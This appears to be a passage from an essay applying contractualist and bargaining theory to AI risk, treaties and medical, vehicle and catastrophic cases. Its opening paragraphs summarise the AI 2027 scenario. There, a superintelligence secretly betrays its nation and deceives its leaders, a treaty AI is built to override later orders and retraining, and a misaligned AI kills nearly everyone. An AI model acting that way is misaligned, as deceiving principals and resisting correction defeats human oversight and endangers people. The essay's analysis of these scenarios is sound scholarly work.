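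The best-known description of a treaty-keeping AI is in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence negotiate in secret. They divide the resources of space according to their relative power, so the American AI gets most of them. Neither trusts the other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt at retraining. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

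The replacement is gradual, and the chips already running Consensus-1 help protect it. If one side reneges when 30 percent of its chips run Consensus-1, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as everything its rival has. The rest of a cheating country's own machines would also search for its hidden data centres, so nobody else needs to find every one. Both *d* and *F* in the deterrence condition therefore become very large.

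Each step makes sense for parties who want mutual advantage and don't trust each other. But the Chinese AI doesn't care about China, and it agrees to let the Americans overthrow China's government in return for a few percent more of space. It tells its own leaders only about a decoy treaty. The shared AI enforces whatever the negotiators agreed to, and in this story the Chinese people never learned the terms.

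The scheme also assumes that engineers can reliably give an AI the goal of keeping a treaty. In the AI 2027 ending where alignment fails, the two governments believe Consensus-1 wants both nations to flourish. In fact, its goals are a compromise between those of two misaligned AIs, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues present both endings as forecasts and don't recommend either.

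A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a negotiation among three AIs. Two of them are hostile to human interests and have built up conventional and biological weapons. The third serves the United States and would probably win a war, but it settles for 25 percent of space because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small certain share to a gamble. The others take 50 and 25 percent. Gauthier's proviso would exclude gains made by threatening people with weapons, but Consensus-1 enforces the split anyway.

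The scenario also covers the period between signing the treaty and having a machine to enforce it, because the AIs expect to need nearly a year to manufacture enough of the new chips. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, since inspectors can verify a shutdown by looking. Data centres then come back online gradually as the first new chips arrive and tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm that nobody is using the servers to train AI. Even when Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the three AIs are not entirely sure that they built their agreement into its goals.

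Kokotajlo's team has since published a recommended plan, "AI 2040: Plan A". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it calls for the United States and China to make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, spreads power widely and keeps the arrangement reversible. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports the team's own estimate that the agreement has a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He mainly criticizes the plan for mistaking a shared interest for an incentive-compatible bargain, one that each party does best by keeping. Both countries may fear a runaway AI, just as Ana and Ben both fear an empty reservoir, but each may still gain by cheating.

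Nobody can switch off Consensus-1, so a deal it enforces is less likely to fail than a reversible one. A reversible deal lasts only while each side finds the terms worth keeping, which gives the stronger side a selfish reason to offer better ones.

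## Risks imposed by AI, judged before and after the outcome is known

Nobody can be sure what an AI will do, whatever terms it enforces, so a charter gives people chances of good and bad results. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Ana and Ben's system drains Chandra's well, that a dry well would leave him 30 worse off, as before, and that Ana and Ben could remove the danger by giving up 5 each. A contractualist compares Chandra's complaint with Ana's and with Ben's separately, but she first has to decide how strong his is.

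*Ex ante* contractualists judge each person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known. They multiply a harm by its probability, so Chandra's complaint is worth 3. Because that is less than 5, he can't reasonably reject a principle that lets his neighbours run the risk. *Ex post* contractualists judge complaints by what actually happens to people. If the well runs dry, Chandra will have lost 30, and Ana and Ben would have to justify the principle to someone who has lost that much.

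### Why Scanlon changed his mind

Scanlon took the ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other*, partly because of a case that Suikkanen (2019) sets out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Suppose a rule allows a few people to be chosen at random and subjected to painful, dangerous medical experiments against their will. Beforehand, the rule is a good bet for everyone, because each person will probably get better medicine and probably escape selection. If people have to discount their complaints by the improbability of the harm, nobody can reject the rule, yet the people experimented on plainly have reason to.

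In 1998 the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau gave another argument for the ex post view. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You could clear the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, and the injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer has a one percent chance of the injury, so his complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau objected that we already know somebody will be injured, and not knowing who it will be doesn't make the injury less severe.

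The problem with the ex post view is that it seems to forbid ordinary activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars for years until a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. Looking back, he would have been better off if nobody drove, and no one else's loss from a ban on driving would be as bad as an early death. In a city of millions, someone will always die this way. Elizabeth Ashford and the law professor Barbara Fried both raised this objection, and critics have extended it to flying and building bridges.

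Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles refusing to add up people's interests would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. She has also pointed out that almost no harm is certain in advance, since even someone who pulls the trigger of a gun aimed at your head may have forgotten to load it. So contractualists can't treat risk as a special topic to address later.

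Scanlon's first answer was that people may impose risks if they take reasonable precautions. But Bob can always name one more precaution that would have saved him, and Scanlon's answer doesn't specify how many are enough. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve had raised a problem for Scanlon's account of responsibility, and in his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon traced it to the way contractualism deals with risk. By then he had moved to the ex ante view, crediting an early version of an article by the philosopher Johann Frick.

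### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we produce a vaccine, and we can produce only one.

| | What happens to the children | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, each with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
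| Vaccine 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 recover fully, and 1,000 known children with a particular genotype die | Certain death | Death |

Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last. The ex post view implies choosing Vaccine 1, under which a million children lose the use of a leg. It also implies little difference between the other two vaccines, since about a thousand children die under either.

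Frick defends his ranking by considering one child at a time. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that for a child called Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. Adding other children with the same prospects, even a million of them, doesn't change the choice, because their interests don't conflict. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew. We could not say this to the families of the thousand children whom Vaccine 3 was certain to fail.

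Rüger admits finding this argument "very seductive". An ex post contractualist must hold that a gamble which is right for Ann becomes wrong when enough other children take it too, even though this makes no difference to her.

### Victims without names

Rüger's objection starts from a small change to the third vaccine. Researchers have tested all the children and found exactly a thousand for whom the vaccine won't work, but their database has crashed and nobody can tell which thousand. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. If a technician recovers the files, the view forbids it, although the vaccine would fail the same children either way.

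He sharpens the point with a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, where flying debris will disfigure the occupants and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. But suppose the boxes are opaque and any hostage could be in any box. If the villain shoots the ordinary box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots the other 25, it is about 9.52. So the ex ante view allows us to let the person in the ordinary box die to spare the others a minor injury, which is the kind of sacrifice that contractualists set out to prevent.

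In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) tries to keep the ex ante approach while avoiding this result. He borrows two cases from Otsuka in which a government must choose between a side effect that costs Bob Johnson, a Florida man, his leg and one that kills exactly one of forty million Californians. In the first case, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. In the second, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick the victim at random. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both cases.

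Steuwer would sacrifice it only in the first case, where somebody is already certain to die. We can't name her, but we can address her as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Any particular resident is unlikely to be that person only in the sense that we don't know who she is, and she has no real chance of surviving. He calls her *doomed*. Under the roulette wheel, the victim is *luckless*, because every Californian really did have an excellent chance of survival. He thinks we should discount complaints by real chances in the world but not by our own ignorance, so he would save Zeta whether or not the boxes are opaque.

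To show that people care about this difference, Steuwer tells a wartime story, which its source could not vouch for, about an air base whose pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half the planes had carried extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight, the other half could have stayed home, and half the pilots would have lived. The base rejected the plan. Rüger replies to this kind of view that real chances may not exist, if the past and the laws of physics settle everything, and that a moral theory that depends on real chances is weaker for it.

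The distinction matters for AI because a trained model's internal numbers usually stay fixed while people use it. If a flaw in those numbers makes a medical model misread patients with some rare combination of symptoms, the next such patient is doomed in Steuwer's sense, even though no engineer could identify her. In his view, she has a full-strength complaint against the model's release, even if the developers didn't know about the flaw. Frick would discount her complaint if finding the flaw would cost more than anyone could reasonably ask the developers to spend. Both would want developers to test the model.

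### Later stages, and a mixed view

To answer Scanlon's medical experiments, Frick proposes a *decomposition test*, which requires each deliberate act in carrying out a policy to be justifiable to everyone when it is done. Vaccine 2 passes because the injection is in each child's interest when the nurse gives it. The experiments fail because, by the time a doctor begins one, a particular unwilling person faces certain harm.

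Suikkanen starts from the ex post view but thinks people can object to the risks they lived under as well as to what finally happens to them. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a complaint. So a child with a paralysed leg can object to the paralysis and to a policy that made it certain, while a child whom Vaccine 2 fails can object to dying and to having faced a 0.1 percent risk of it. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, his view favours Vaccine 2, as Frick wanted.

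This looks like counting the paralysis twice, since the risk under Vaccine 1 is the certainty of that harm. Suikkanen also considers it a strength that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts we find plausible in such cases. This flexibility protects the view from counterexamples, but someone has to decide how much weight a risk gets before the view can guide anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

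### A million users and two ways to fail

Another pair of Steuwer's cases fits AI closely. Suppose an AI medical assistant serves a million people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of it. In the first version, the assistant makes rare fatal errors, and each user's risk is independent of the others'. In the second, it never makes such errors, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single failure, such as a corrupted update, kills every user.

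If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance that nobody dies is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one person dies is therefore about 63 percent.

| | Independent errors | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
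| Chance that at least one user dies | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that at least two die | 26% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that all die | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

An ex ante contractualist considers only each user's prospects, shown in the first row, so she judges the two systems alike. Suppose a safeguard would remove either danger but slow the assistant for everybody. If a user would rather run a one-in-a-million risk than put up with the delay, the developers may, on this view, leave the safeguard out of both systems. That preference is plausible, since many people accept about that much risk to make a long drive.

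The ex post view needs adjusting before it applies here, because neither system is certain to kill anyone. The natural adjustment, which Steuwer calls *ex post discounting*, ranks the users in each possible outcome from worst off to best off and gives each place in the ranking a complaint weighted by the chance that its occupant will be harmed. With independent errors, the worst-off user has 63 percent of a full complaint against death, and the second worst-off has 26 percent. With the shared failure, every place has a millionth of a complaint. Since 63 percent of a complaint against death outweighs any complaint about delay, the developers must add the safeguard to the first system, but they may leave it out of the second.

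Steuwer objects that two policies with the same expected deaths should be equally hard to justify, because a death is equally bad for the person who dies however many others die with her. He doesn't go as far as the many people who would expect the opposite verdict because only the second system could kill a million people at once. The weighted complaints do add up to 1 in both columns, since 63 percent, 26 percent, 8 percent and so on total 1, as do a million millionths. But an ex post contractualist who adds up a million tiny complaints in the second system will find it hard to explain why she may not add up the football viewers' disappointments against Jones.

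She could answer that even a tiny risk of death is a different kind of burden from missing part of a match. Steuwer replies that an ex ante contractualist could say the same, so the ex post view would lose one of its main advantages.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, instead gives up the demand for equal treatment. Contractualists want to justify themselves to actual people, so Zameska argues that they must give priority to positions they know somebody will occupy, such as that of "the person who dies" under a policy certain to kill someone. Policies with the same expected deaths can then differ in how hard they are to justify. Neither version of the assistant is certain to kill anyone, but with independent errors the chance of at least one death approaches certainty as the service grows. With ten million users, it is above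 99.99 percent.

That dependence on size is a problem. Steuwer imagines a risky chemical that would clean the water of a whole state. If the state government decides for all forty million residents, somebody will probably die and the ex post view may forbid the chemical. If each county decides for itself, the chance of a death in a county of 450,000 is only about 1 percent, and every county may go ahead. A company could exploit this by splitting a million users among a thousand regional services. Each service would have only a 0.1 percent chance of killing anyone, even though every user would face the same risk from the same software as before.

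### Cars and hospitals

Driverless cars replace human driving, which already kills people, so they are easier to justify than a new convenience would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cut a passenger's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 3, but raise the risk for pedestrians who never ride in them from 2 to 4. Ex ante, a passenger's complaint against banning the cars is 7 in 100,000 and a pedestrian's complaint against allowing them is 2, so the cars should be allowed. With a million people in each group, the ex post view gives the same result. Somebody dies under either policy, so the strongest complaints are equal and the number of deaths can decide the matter, which favors the cars because they lead to about 70 deaths instead of 120.

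The pedestrians may still have a good objection to how the cars drive. Suppose slower software would cut their risk from 4 back to 2 in 100,000 and raise the passengers' risk from 3 to 4. A pedestrian's complaint against the fast software is then 2 in 100,000 and a passenger's complaint against the slow software is only 1, so the company has to slow the cars down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life and is killed by debris falling from an aeroplane. Contractualists can answer Jeb that he, like everyone, gains from living where people may pursue their own goals. That gives him a reason to tolerate aeroplanes but hardly justifies operating them carelessly.

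A crash rule that lowers everyone's risk in advance may still be hard to justify when it later requires a car to kill someone. The philosopher Frances Kamm compared two ambulance policies. The first lets ambulances speed when this saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill. The second also forbids the driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road if the five patients on board would die from the delay. Many people accept the first and reject the second. A company that programs a car to run down one pedestrian whenever this saves five passengers has adopted something like the second policy, even if the program lowers everyone's risk.

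Under Frick's decomposition test, we have to consider the moment of the crash, when the pedestrian is a particular person facing certain death. But each of the five passengers faces death too, so the individual complaints are equal and the tie-break favours the five. To protect the pedestrian, a contractualist has to add that people have a stronger complaint against being run over than against not being rescued. The lack of a human driver deciding at that moment shouldn't matter, because the programmers knew what the car would do to someone in the pedestrian's place.

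Hospitals face choices like the one in Frick's miners case, where Gareth is trapped underground and will die unless the company spends its whole safety budget on rescuing him. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for a hundred other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving two lives on average. Ex ante, Gareth's complaint is far stronger than that of a miner whose risk would fall by two percentage points, so we rescue him. Frick thinks an ex post contractualist would let him die, since two deaths outnumber one. Rüger denies this, because there is only about a 60 percent chance that skipping the safety work would cause two or more deaths.

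If there were a million other miners, the safety work would save 20,000 lives, but on the ex ante view we should still rescue Gareth. Frick concedes that this goes too far and adds a principle about people's well-being in general. An AI that allocates a national health budget would constantly face the large version of this case. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, studies the same tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. He concludes that ex ante contractualism fits many of our intuitions about such cases but probably can't be a complete ethics of risk.

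Better prediction would also change the ex ante verdict. Today a hospital may know only that about 1 percent of a group will have a stroke. If an AI predicts that Maria has an 80 percent chance, her complaint becomes nearly as strong as Gareth's, and the hospital owes her much more than it did before. This seems right, but it gives an unscrupulous hospital a reason not to run the prediction. Frick can reply that a hospital may plead ignorance only when finding out would be too expensive, and cheap predictions weaken that excuse.

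Averages can also hide conflicts between patients. In one of Steuwer's examples, a doctor must give Deborah and Eric the same treatment. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know who has which. If she assumes each is equally likely to have either disease, their interests appear to coincide, although whatever she does will help one at the other's expense. A triage system that works from average risks could make the same mistake for thousands of patients and report that its policy was in everyone's interest.

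### When everyone could die

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected death toll is eight million, but each person faces only a 0.1 percent risk.

Those are the odds of Vaccine 2, which Frick thought worth taking to save a child from a paralysed leg. If the AI would bring every person on Earth a benefit of that size, the ex ante view permits the release. Ex post discounting also permits it, because when everyone shares one fate, even the worst-off person's complaint is discounted to a thousandth of its full strength. Under ex post discounting, there would be a much stronger objection to a system that was sure to kill a few dozen people, scattered around the world, who would otherwise have lived.

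Unequal benefits don't strengthen the case for delay. If a patient has a 50 percent chance of being cured if the AI is released now and no chance if it is released later, her complaint against delay is 500 times as strong as any single person's complaint against the risk. Comparing complaints one against one therefore favours immediate release. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* examines what contractualism implies for charitable spending, as part of a series on whether to prioritise threats to humanity's survival. Its title suggests that contractualism instead favours the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets to people at high risk today. In both cases, a large benefit to one person outweighs a tiny reduction in risk for each of billions.

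A contractualist can resist in two ways. The first, following Frick, is to say that we have reasons beyond what we owe to each individual, including reasons to care about people who would never be born. Rüger objects that once both sides can appeal to such reasons, it is unclear what contractualism still contributes. The second is to count more losses in each individual's complaint. Someone who dies in a common catastrophe loses her own life, her children, her friends and anyone who might have carried on her work, and she may complain of all these losses because they are burdens on her. A one-in-a-million chance of dying with everybody else is then worse for her than the same chance of dying alone, so even an ex ante contractualist can distinguish the two medical assistants if their users care about one another.

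This second reply seems better because it stays within the theory, but it doesn't let us multiply anyone's complaint by eight billion, so the patient's 50 percent chance of a cure might still prevail.

Warnings can weaken a complaint about being exposed to a risk, though less for AI than in most cases. Scanlon discussed city officials who must remove hazardous waste and warn residents to stay indoors. A resident who ignores the warning and climbs the fence around the site has only a weak complaint, because people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. Critics replied with a case in which removing the waste secretly would injure fewer people, since nobody would become curious. Contractualists still prefer the warnings, arguing that officials shouldn't hide risks from adults. A developer who conceals the dangers of a powerful AI wrongs people in the same way.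 But publishing those dangers helps people less than the city's warnings do, because individuals can't choose to avoid a global catastrophe.

### Prospects are what principals bargain over

In Nash's bargaining model, utilities are defined over gambles as well as certain outcomes, so parties who bargain over a risky AI are bargaining over their prospects. They know who they are but not how things will turn out, as under Buchanan's veil of uncertainty. Many bargains are therefore acceptable ex ante, when judged by each person's prospects, but not ex post, when judged by how each person fares.

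Suppose a thousand farms share one AI, and each owner gets a utility of 45 from it, as Ben does. A faster setting would raise this to 55, but each farm would run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a flood that leaves its owner at −200. Each owner's expected utility would rise from 45 to about 54.7, so all thousand would agree to the change. But there is a 63 percent chance that at least one farm floods, and its owner would then be 245 worse off than under the old setting. The ex post view discounts that loss by the 63 percent chance that someone suffers it, which gives about 155. An owner who has to do without the faster setting loses only 10, so the ex post view rules it out even though every owner would agree to it.

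If a single fault would flood all thousand farms at once, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the weighted complaint falls to about 0.25 and the deal is permissible on the ex post view. Principals who followed this view would therefore have a reason to link their risks, even though doing so wouldn't improve any one farm's prospects.

That is a serious objection to the ex post view as a limit on what consenting parties may do. Steuwer points out, however, that agreement under ignorance counts for less when the facts are already settled. If the flood will strike whichever farm has a hidden weakness in its bank, the owner of that farm agreed only because nobody had surveyed the land. So before the principals rely on everyone's good prospects, they should find out whatever they easily can about who is likely to lose.

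The ex ante view also makes demands that no bargain would meet, because it counts the prospects of outsiders, whom the parties have no reason to consider. Chandra's complaint of 3 was too weak to require Ana and Ben to give up 5 each, but if the chance of draining his well rose to one in four, his complaint would be 7.5 and they would have to act. The ex post view protects outsiders more as their number grows. If thirty neighbours each ran Chandra's original risk independently, and the same precaution would protect them all, the chance of at least one dry well would be 96 percent, and the complaint would be almost 29.

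Compensation can bring the two views closer. If each of the thousand farms pays a little into a fund that rebuilds any flooded farm, the flooded owner has much less to complain about, and the faster setting may be acceptable on the ex post view. Owners who dislike risk would set up such a fund for their own sake, but they have no selfish reason to extend it to Chandra. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why society owes anything to the victims of useful but risky practices, since on that view only their prospects matter, not what became of them. An ex post contractualist can say that Chandra should have his 30 back. Nobody can compensate a user whom the AI has killed, so the two views still differ on lethal risks.

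## Bargaining within limits no one could reasonably reject

A contract between Ana and Ben leaves Chandra out, whether they bargain over guaranteed results or over prospects. Scanlon's test protects Chandra, but several ways of dividing the rest between Ana and Ben may pass it. Some philosophers therefore combine the two ideas, letting people bargain within limits that are justified separately.

### Fair institutions, private deals

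Rawls applied his principles of justice to what he called the *basic structure* of society. *Basic structure of society* (Reidy, 2015) describes this as the system of institutions that forms the background against which individuals and associations deal with one another. It includes property law and taxation but not individual sales. If the background is fair, a farmer selling a tractor may ask for the best price she can get without considering whether the sale helps the worst-off.

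Rawls called the original position "the appropriate initial status quo", whereas Buchanan started from whatever people hold today.

Rawls's division of labour leaves room for bargaining, and Scanlon's account of the *value of choice* explains why we should want it. Scanlon first developed the account in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he gives three kinds of reason for wanting what happens to us to depend on our choices. We are more likely to get a meal we enjoy if we order it ourselves. A present means more if the giver chose it. Teenagers may feel humiliated when their mothers pick their clothes, because it suggests they aren't competent to choose. Ana and Ben have similar reasons to reject a charter under which a committee decides how much water each field gets.

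The account also limits how much a signature proves. Scanlon imagines a gym that is closing and warns members to empty their lockers by April 1. He means to collect his shoes but forgets, and the owners give them away. The owners are justified because he had a fair chance to keep his shoes, even though he never chose to lose them. This justification depends on having a choice under good enough conditions, so Ben's signature carries little weight if he signed (112, 6) while his crop was dying. Chandra had no choice at all, so no agreement between Ana and Ben can weaken his complaint.

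### The farm in two stages

Suppose the first stage requires the system to spare Chandra's well in version (a), or to send him the forecasts in version (b). This lowers Ana's and Ben's payoffs by 5 each, whichever policy they choose. The frontier they bargain over now joins (−5, 55), (55, 40) and (115, −5). The fallback stays at (0, 0), since a system that is switched off neither drains wells nor makes forecasts.

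| Rule in the second stage | Without the first stage | With the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (60, 45) | (55, 40) |
| Minimax relative concession | (72, 36) | about (65, 32) |
| Equal gains | (48, 48) | (43, 43) |

Chandra gains his 30 whichever rule Ana and Ben use.

The Nash solution stays at the corner of the frontier because moving either way would reduce one party's gain by a larger percentage than it would increase the other's.

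Under Gauthier's rule, Ana's best claim falls from 120 to about 108 and Ben's from 60 to about 54. Each still concedes about 40 percent. The safeguard itself takes 5 from each of them, but Ana ends up nearly 7 worse off than before and Ben less than 4. So the second stage can redistribute the loss from the first.

### What belongs in the first stage

Only Ana and Ben take part in the second stage, so the first stage must cover everything they owe to outsiders. It can protect Ana and Ben less, because they can partly look after themselves. They mainly need protection against lies, threats and terms extracted in an emergency.

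Including more claims leaves less to bargain over. If nine neighbours each had a claim like Chandra's, and each claim reduced what Ana and Ben could gain by as much as hers does, the equal-gains outcome would fall to (3, 3). With ten such neighbours, no policy would leave both Ana and Ben better off than switching the system off.

In version (a) that seems the right result, because a system that can't cover the cost of sparing ten wells was profitable only at the neighbours' expense. In version (b) the requirement would be self-defeating, because Ana and Ben would leave the system off and nobody would get forecasts. A ban on draining wells can probably apply however many wells there are, but a duty to send forecasts needs an upper limit.

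Ana and Ben can't write these limits themselves, since each gains 5 by leaving Chandra out. Even if Ben felt uneasy about that, Ana could offer him a larger share to go along. A legislature, a court or a panel that includes outsiders would have to set the limits first, and the AI would have to observe them whatever its principals later agreed.

### Luck in the second stage

A contractualist can object that protecting Chandra does not help Ben. If Ana could get 40 on her own, the second-stage Nash solution would move from (55, 40) to about (74.2, 25.6), so the luck that gave her that fallback would still determine the division.

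Part of the answer is that first-stage principles also govern what people do alone. Suppose Ana would earn her 40 by running her own system, which would drain Chandra's well, and she could spare the well by giving up 5 of the 40. Then she may count only 35 as her fallback, and the Nash solution becomes about (71.7, 27.5). If she would instead earn the 40 by draining Ben's pond, she may count none of it, and the solution returns to (55, 40).

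That leaves the lucky spring on her land. The contractualist has to ask whether Ben could reasonably reject a principle that lets Ana count it in her fallback. If he could, the bargain ends at (55, 40), and if he couldn't, it ends at (74.2, 25.6). So the fallback does need its own justification if the result is to be justifiable to Ben, and bargaining can't provide one because it starts from the fallback.

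This still leaves Ana and Ben something to decide. From a fallback of (0, 0), they might settle anywhere between (43, 43) and (65, 32), depending on how they negotiate. Given the value of choice, Ben could hardly reject a principle that lets neighbours settle such things themselves when they start from fair positions.

### Why would the powerful accept the limits?

The contractarian's objection is about Ana's reasons. Sparing Chandra costs her 5 and brings her nothing.

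The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed a test of justifiability that supports Ana. As Scanlon (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, the test counts a principle as justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no principle on the subject. So one person who doesn't care about Chandra is enough to defeat a duty to aid him. Scanlon calls his own test *interactive* because whether Ana's reason for rejecting a principle is sufficient depends on Chandra's reasons for wanting it, even if she is indifferent to him. Gaus thought his test expressed respect for persons, but Scanlon asks what respect it shows people when others dismiss their need for aid.

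Scanlon thinks we should accept principles justified in this way because they allow us to live with others on terms we have good reason to want, and he can't see how to give a deeper reason. He calls such claims about reasons the bedrock, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand", on which we have to stand. He also concedes that his test tends to make heavy demands on people able to help, so Ana may fear that the first stage will keep growing.

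A practical reply depends on whether the limits bind Ana even if she refuses to share. Suppose she could get 110 from a system of her own that drains Chandra's well. No policy within the limits gives her more than about 108 without leaving Ben below his fallback, so if the limits apply only to the shared system, she will refuse to join and drain the well. But if the law makes her spare the well whether or not she joins, her fallback falls from 110 to 105, and she can gain by joining. So a general law protects Chandra and still leaves Ana a reason to join, whereas a limit that appears only in the charter gives her a reason to stay out. States have no such law above them, so the contractarian's objection is strongest in their case.

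### Moehler's bargain of last resort

The philosopher Michael Moehler tries to give even people without moral motives a reason to accept a limit on their power. Moehler (2019) explains that his book *Minimal Morality* (2018) is about societies whose members may include liberals, people who reject liberalism, and people with no moral commitments.

Moehler's theory has several levels, which he simplifies to two. At the first, people follow whatever moral rules their society has developed, and these rules have authority as long as everyone accepts them on reflection. The second applies only to what he calls *cases of conflict* in *The scope of instrumental morality* (Moehler, 2013). In these cases, the parties have already tried their own moral ideals, the conventions of their society, informed discussion and an independent arbitrator, all without success. The dispute also affects them so badly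 that they may prefer violence or sabotage to leaving it unresolved. Two states close to war over an AI system might qualify, but two firms arguing over a scheduling assistant wouldn't.

In such cases, Moehler proposes the *weak principle of universalization*. Each party may pursue its interests as long as its opponents can start bargaining from at least their minimum standard of living, if the goods in dispute allow it. The parties divide anything above that level according to their relative bargaining power, as in the Nash solution.

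His argument in *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* (2023) relies on prudence. People choose the principle behind a veil of uncertainty like Buchanan's, so they don't know whether they will be the stronger or weaker side in future conflicts. They expect everyone to use whatever power they have, so a principle that ignored power wouldn't keep the peace. But they also want to survive the conflicts they lose, and someone who can't survive under the agreement has no reason to keep it.

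Moehler uses the minimum as the starting point for the bargain, not as a guarantee about its result. Suppose, on the original frontier, that Ana's fallback is 40, Ben's is 0, and Ben needs 20 to live. The ordinary Nash solution is (80, 30), so guaranteeing Ben at least 20 would change nothing. Moehler starts the bargain from (40, 20), which leads to about (66.7, 40). He wants the weakest to share in the gains from lasting peace as well as its safety, and a guarantee alone might leave them at subsistence forever. His rule requires knowing the point at which each person can live, but not comparing Ana's units with Ben's.

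Somebody still has to identify that point. In *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* (2010), Moehler argues that people in Rawls's original position would choose a rule of this kind. He assumes that society agrees on the minimum and that the parties accept the disagreement point. If Ben denies that Ana's spring should count, the second assumption already decides the issue against him.

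Moehler thinks his principle also solves the compliance problem, because it imposes only the restrictions needed for peace, and breaking it would threaten a peace that everyone values more than winning one dispute. That is plausible for an open breach, but Hobbes's Foole would point out that a single secret breach rarely starts a war.

More seriously, the argument assumes that people are roughly equal by nature and can threaten one another. Once the AI guards the canal, Ana and Ben can be confident that they will never be the weaker side against Chandra, so they have no prudential reason to secure his minimum. A state with a decisive lead in AI might reason the same way about its neighbours. Even where the principle applies, it protects a well that Chandra drinks from but not one that only waters his orchard, unless he needs the orchard to live.

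*Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) accepts the theory for the sake of argument, but holds that minimal morality supports only very limited cooperation, so people have good reason to avoid falling back on it. It proposes levels between traditional and minimal morality. For example, two states that disagree about justice might still share a rule against releasing untested systems, and could settle disputes about testing by that rule instead of by relative strength.

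### When the parties disagree about the limits

Both Moehler and the two-stage method put moral rules before bargaining, but they treat dissent differently. Suppose Ana sincerely denies that she owes Chandra anything. For a contractualist, her denial matters only if it is reasonable. In version (a) it isn't, so the limit stands and she may bargain within it. For Moehler, a first-level rule needs her agreement. If she withholds it in a serious enough dispute and arbitration fails, their relative power determines everything above Chandra's minimum.

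This gives strong parties a motive to disagree. If local custom divides the gains equally, at (48, 48), Ana does better by announcing that she no longer believes in the custom. Moehler's conditions are meant to keep ordinary disputes out of the second level, but a party can meet them by rejecting every arbitrator and threatening to wreck the reservoir. An outside body would have to judge whether the other methods had really failed, and a party strong enough to defy an arbitrator could probably defy that body too.

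The two-stage method avoids this incentive only where somebody can decide what is reasonable and enforce the decision. If a state refuses to recognize any limit and no court can compel it, the contractualist can still say that it is acting wrongly, but she has no agreement to offer as an alternative to conflict. Moehler's rule is designed for that situation, and a weak state may prefer its minimum and a small share of the gains to being in the right without an agreement. But if it accepts such terms under threat, the contractualist will still think its complaint about them has not been answered.
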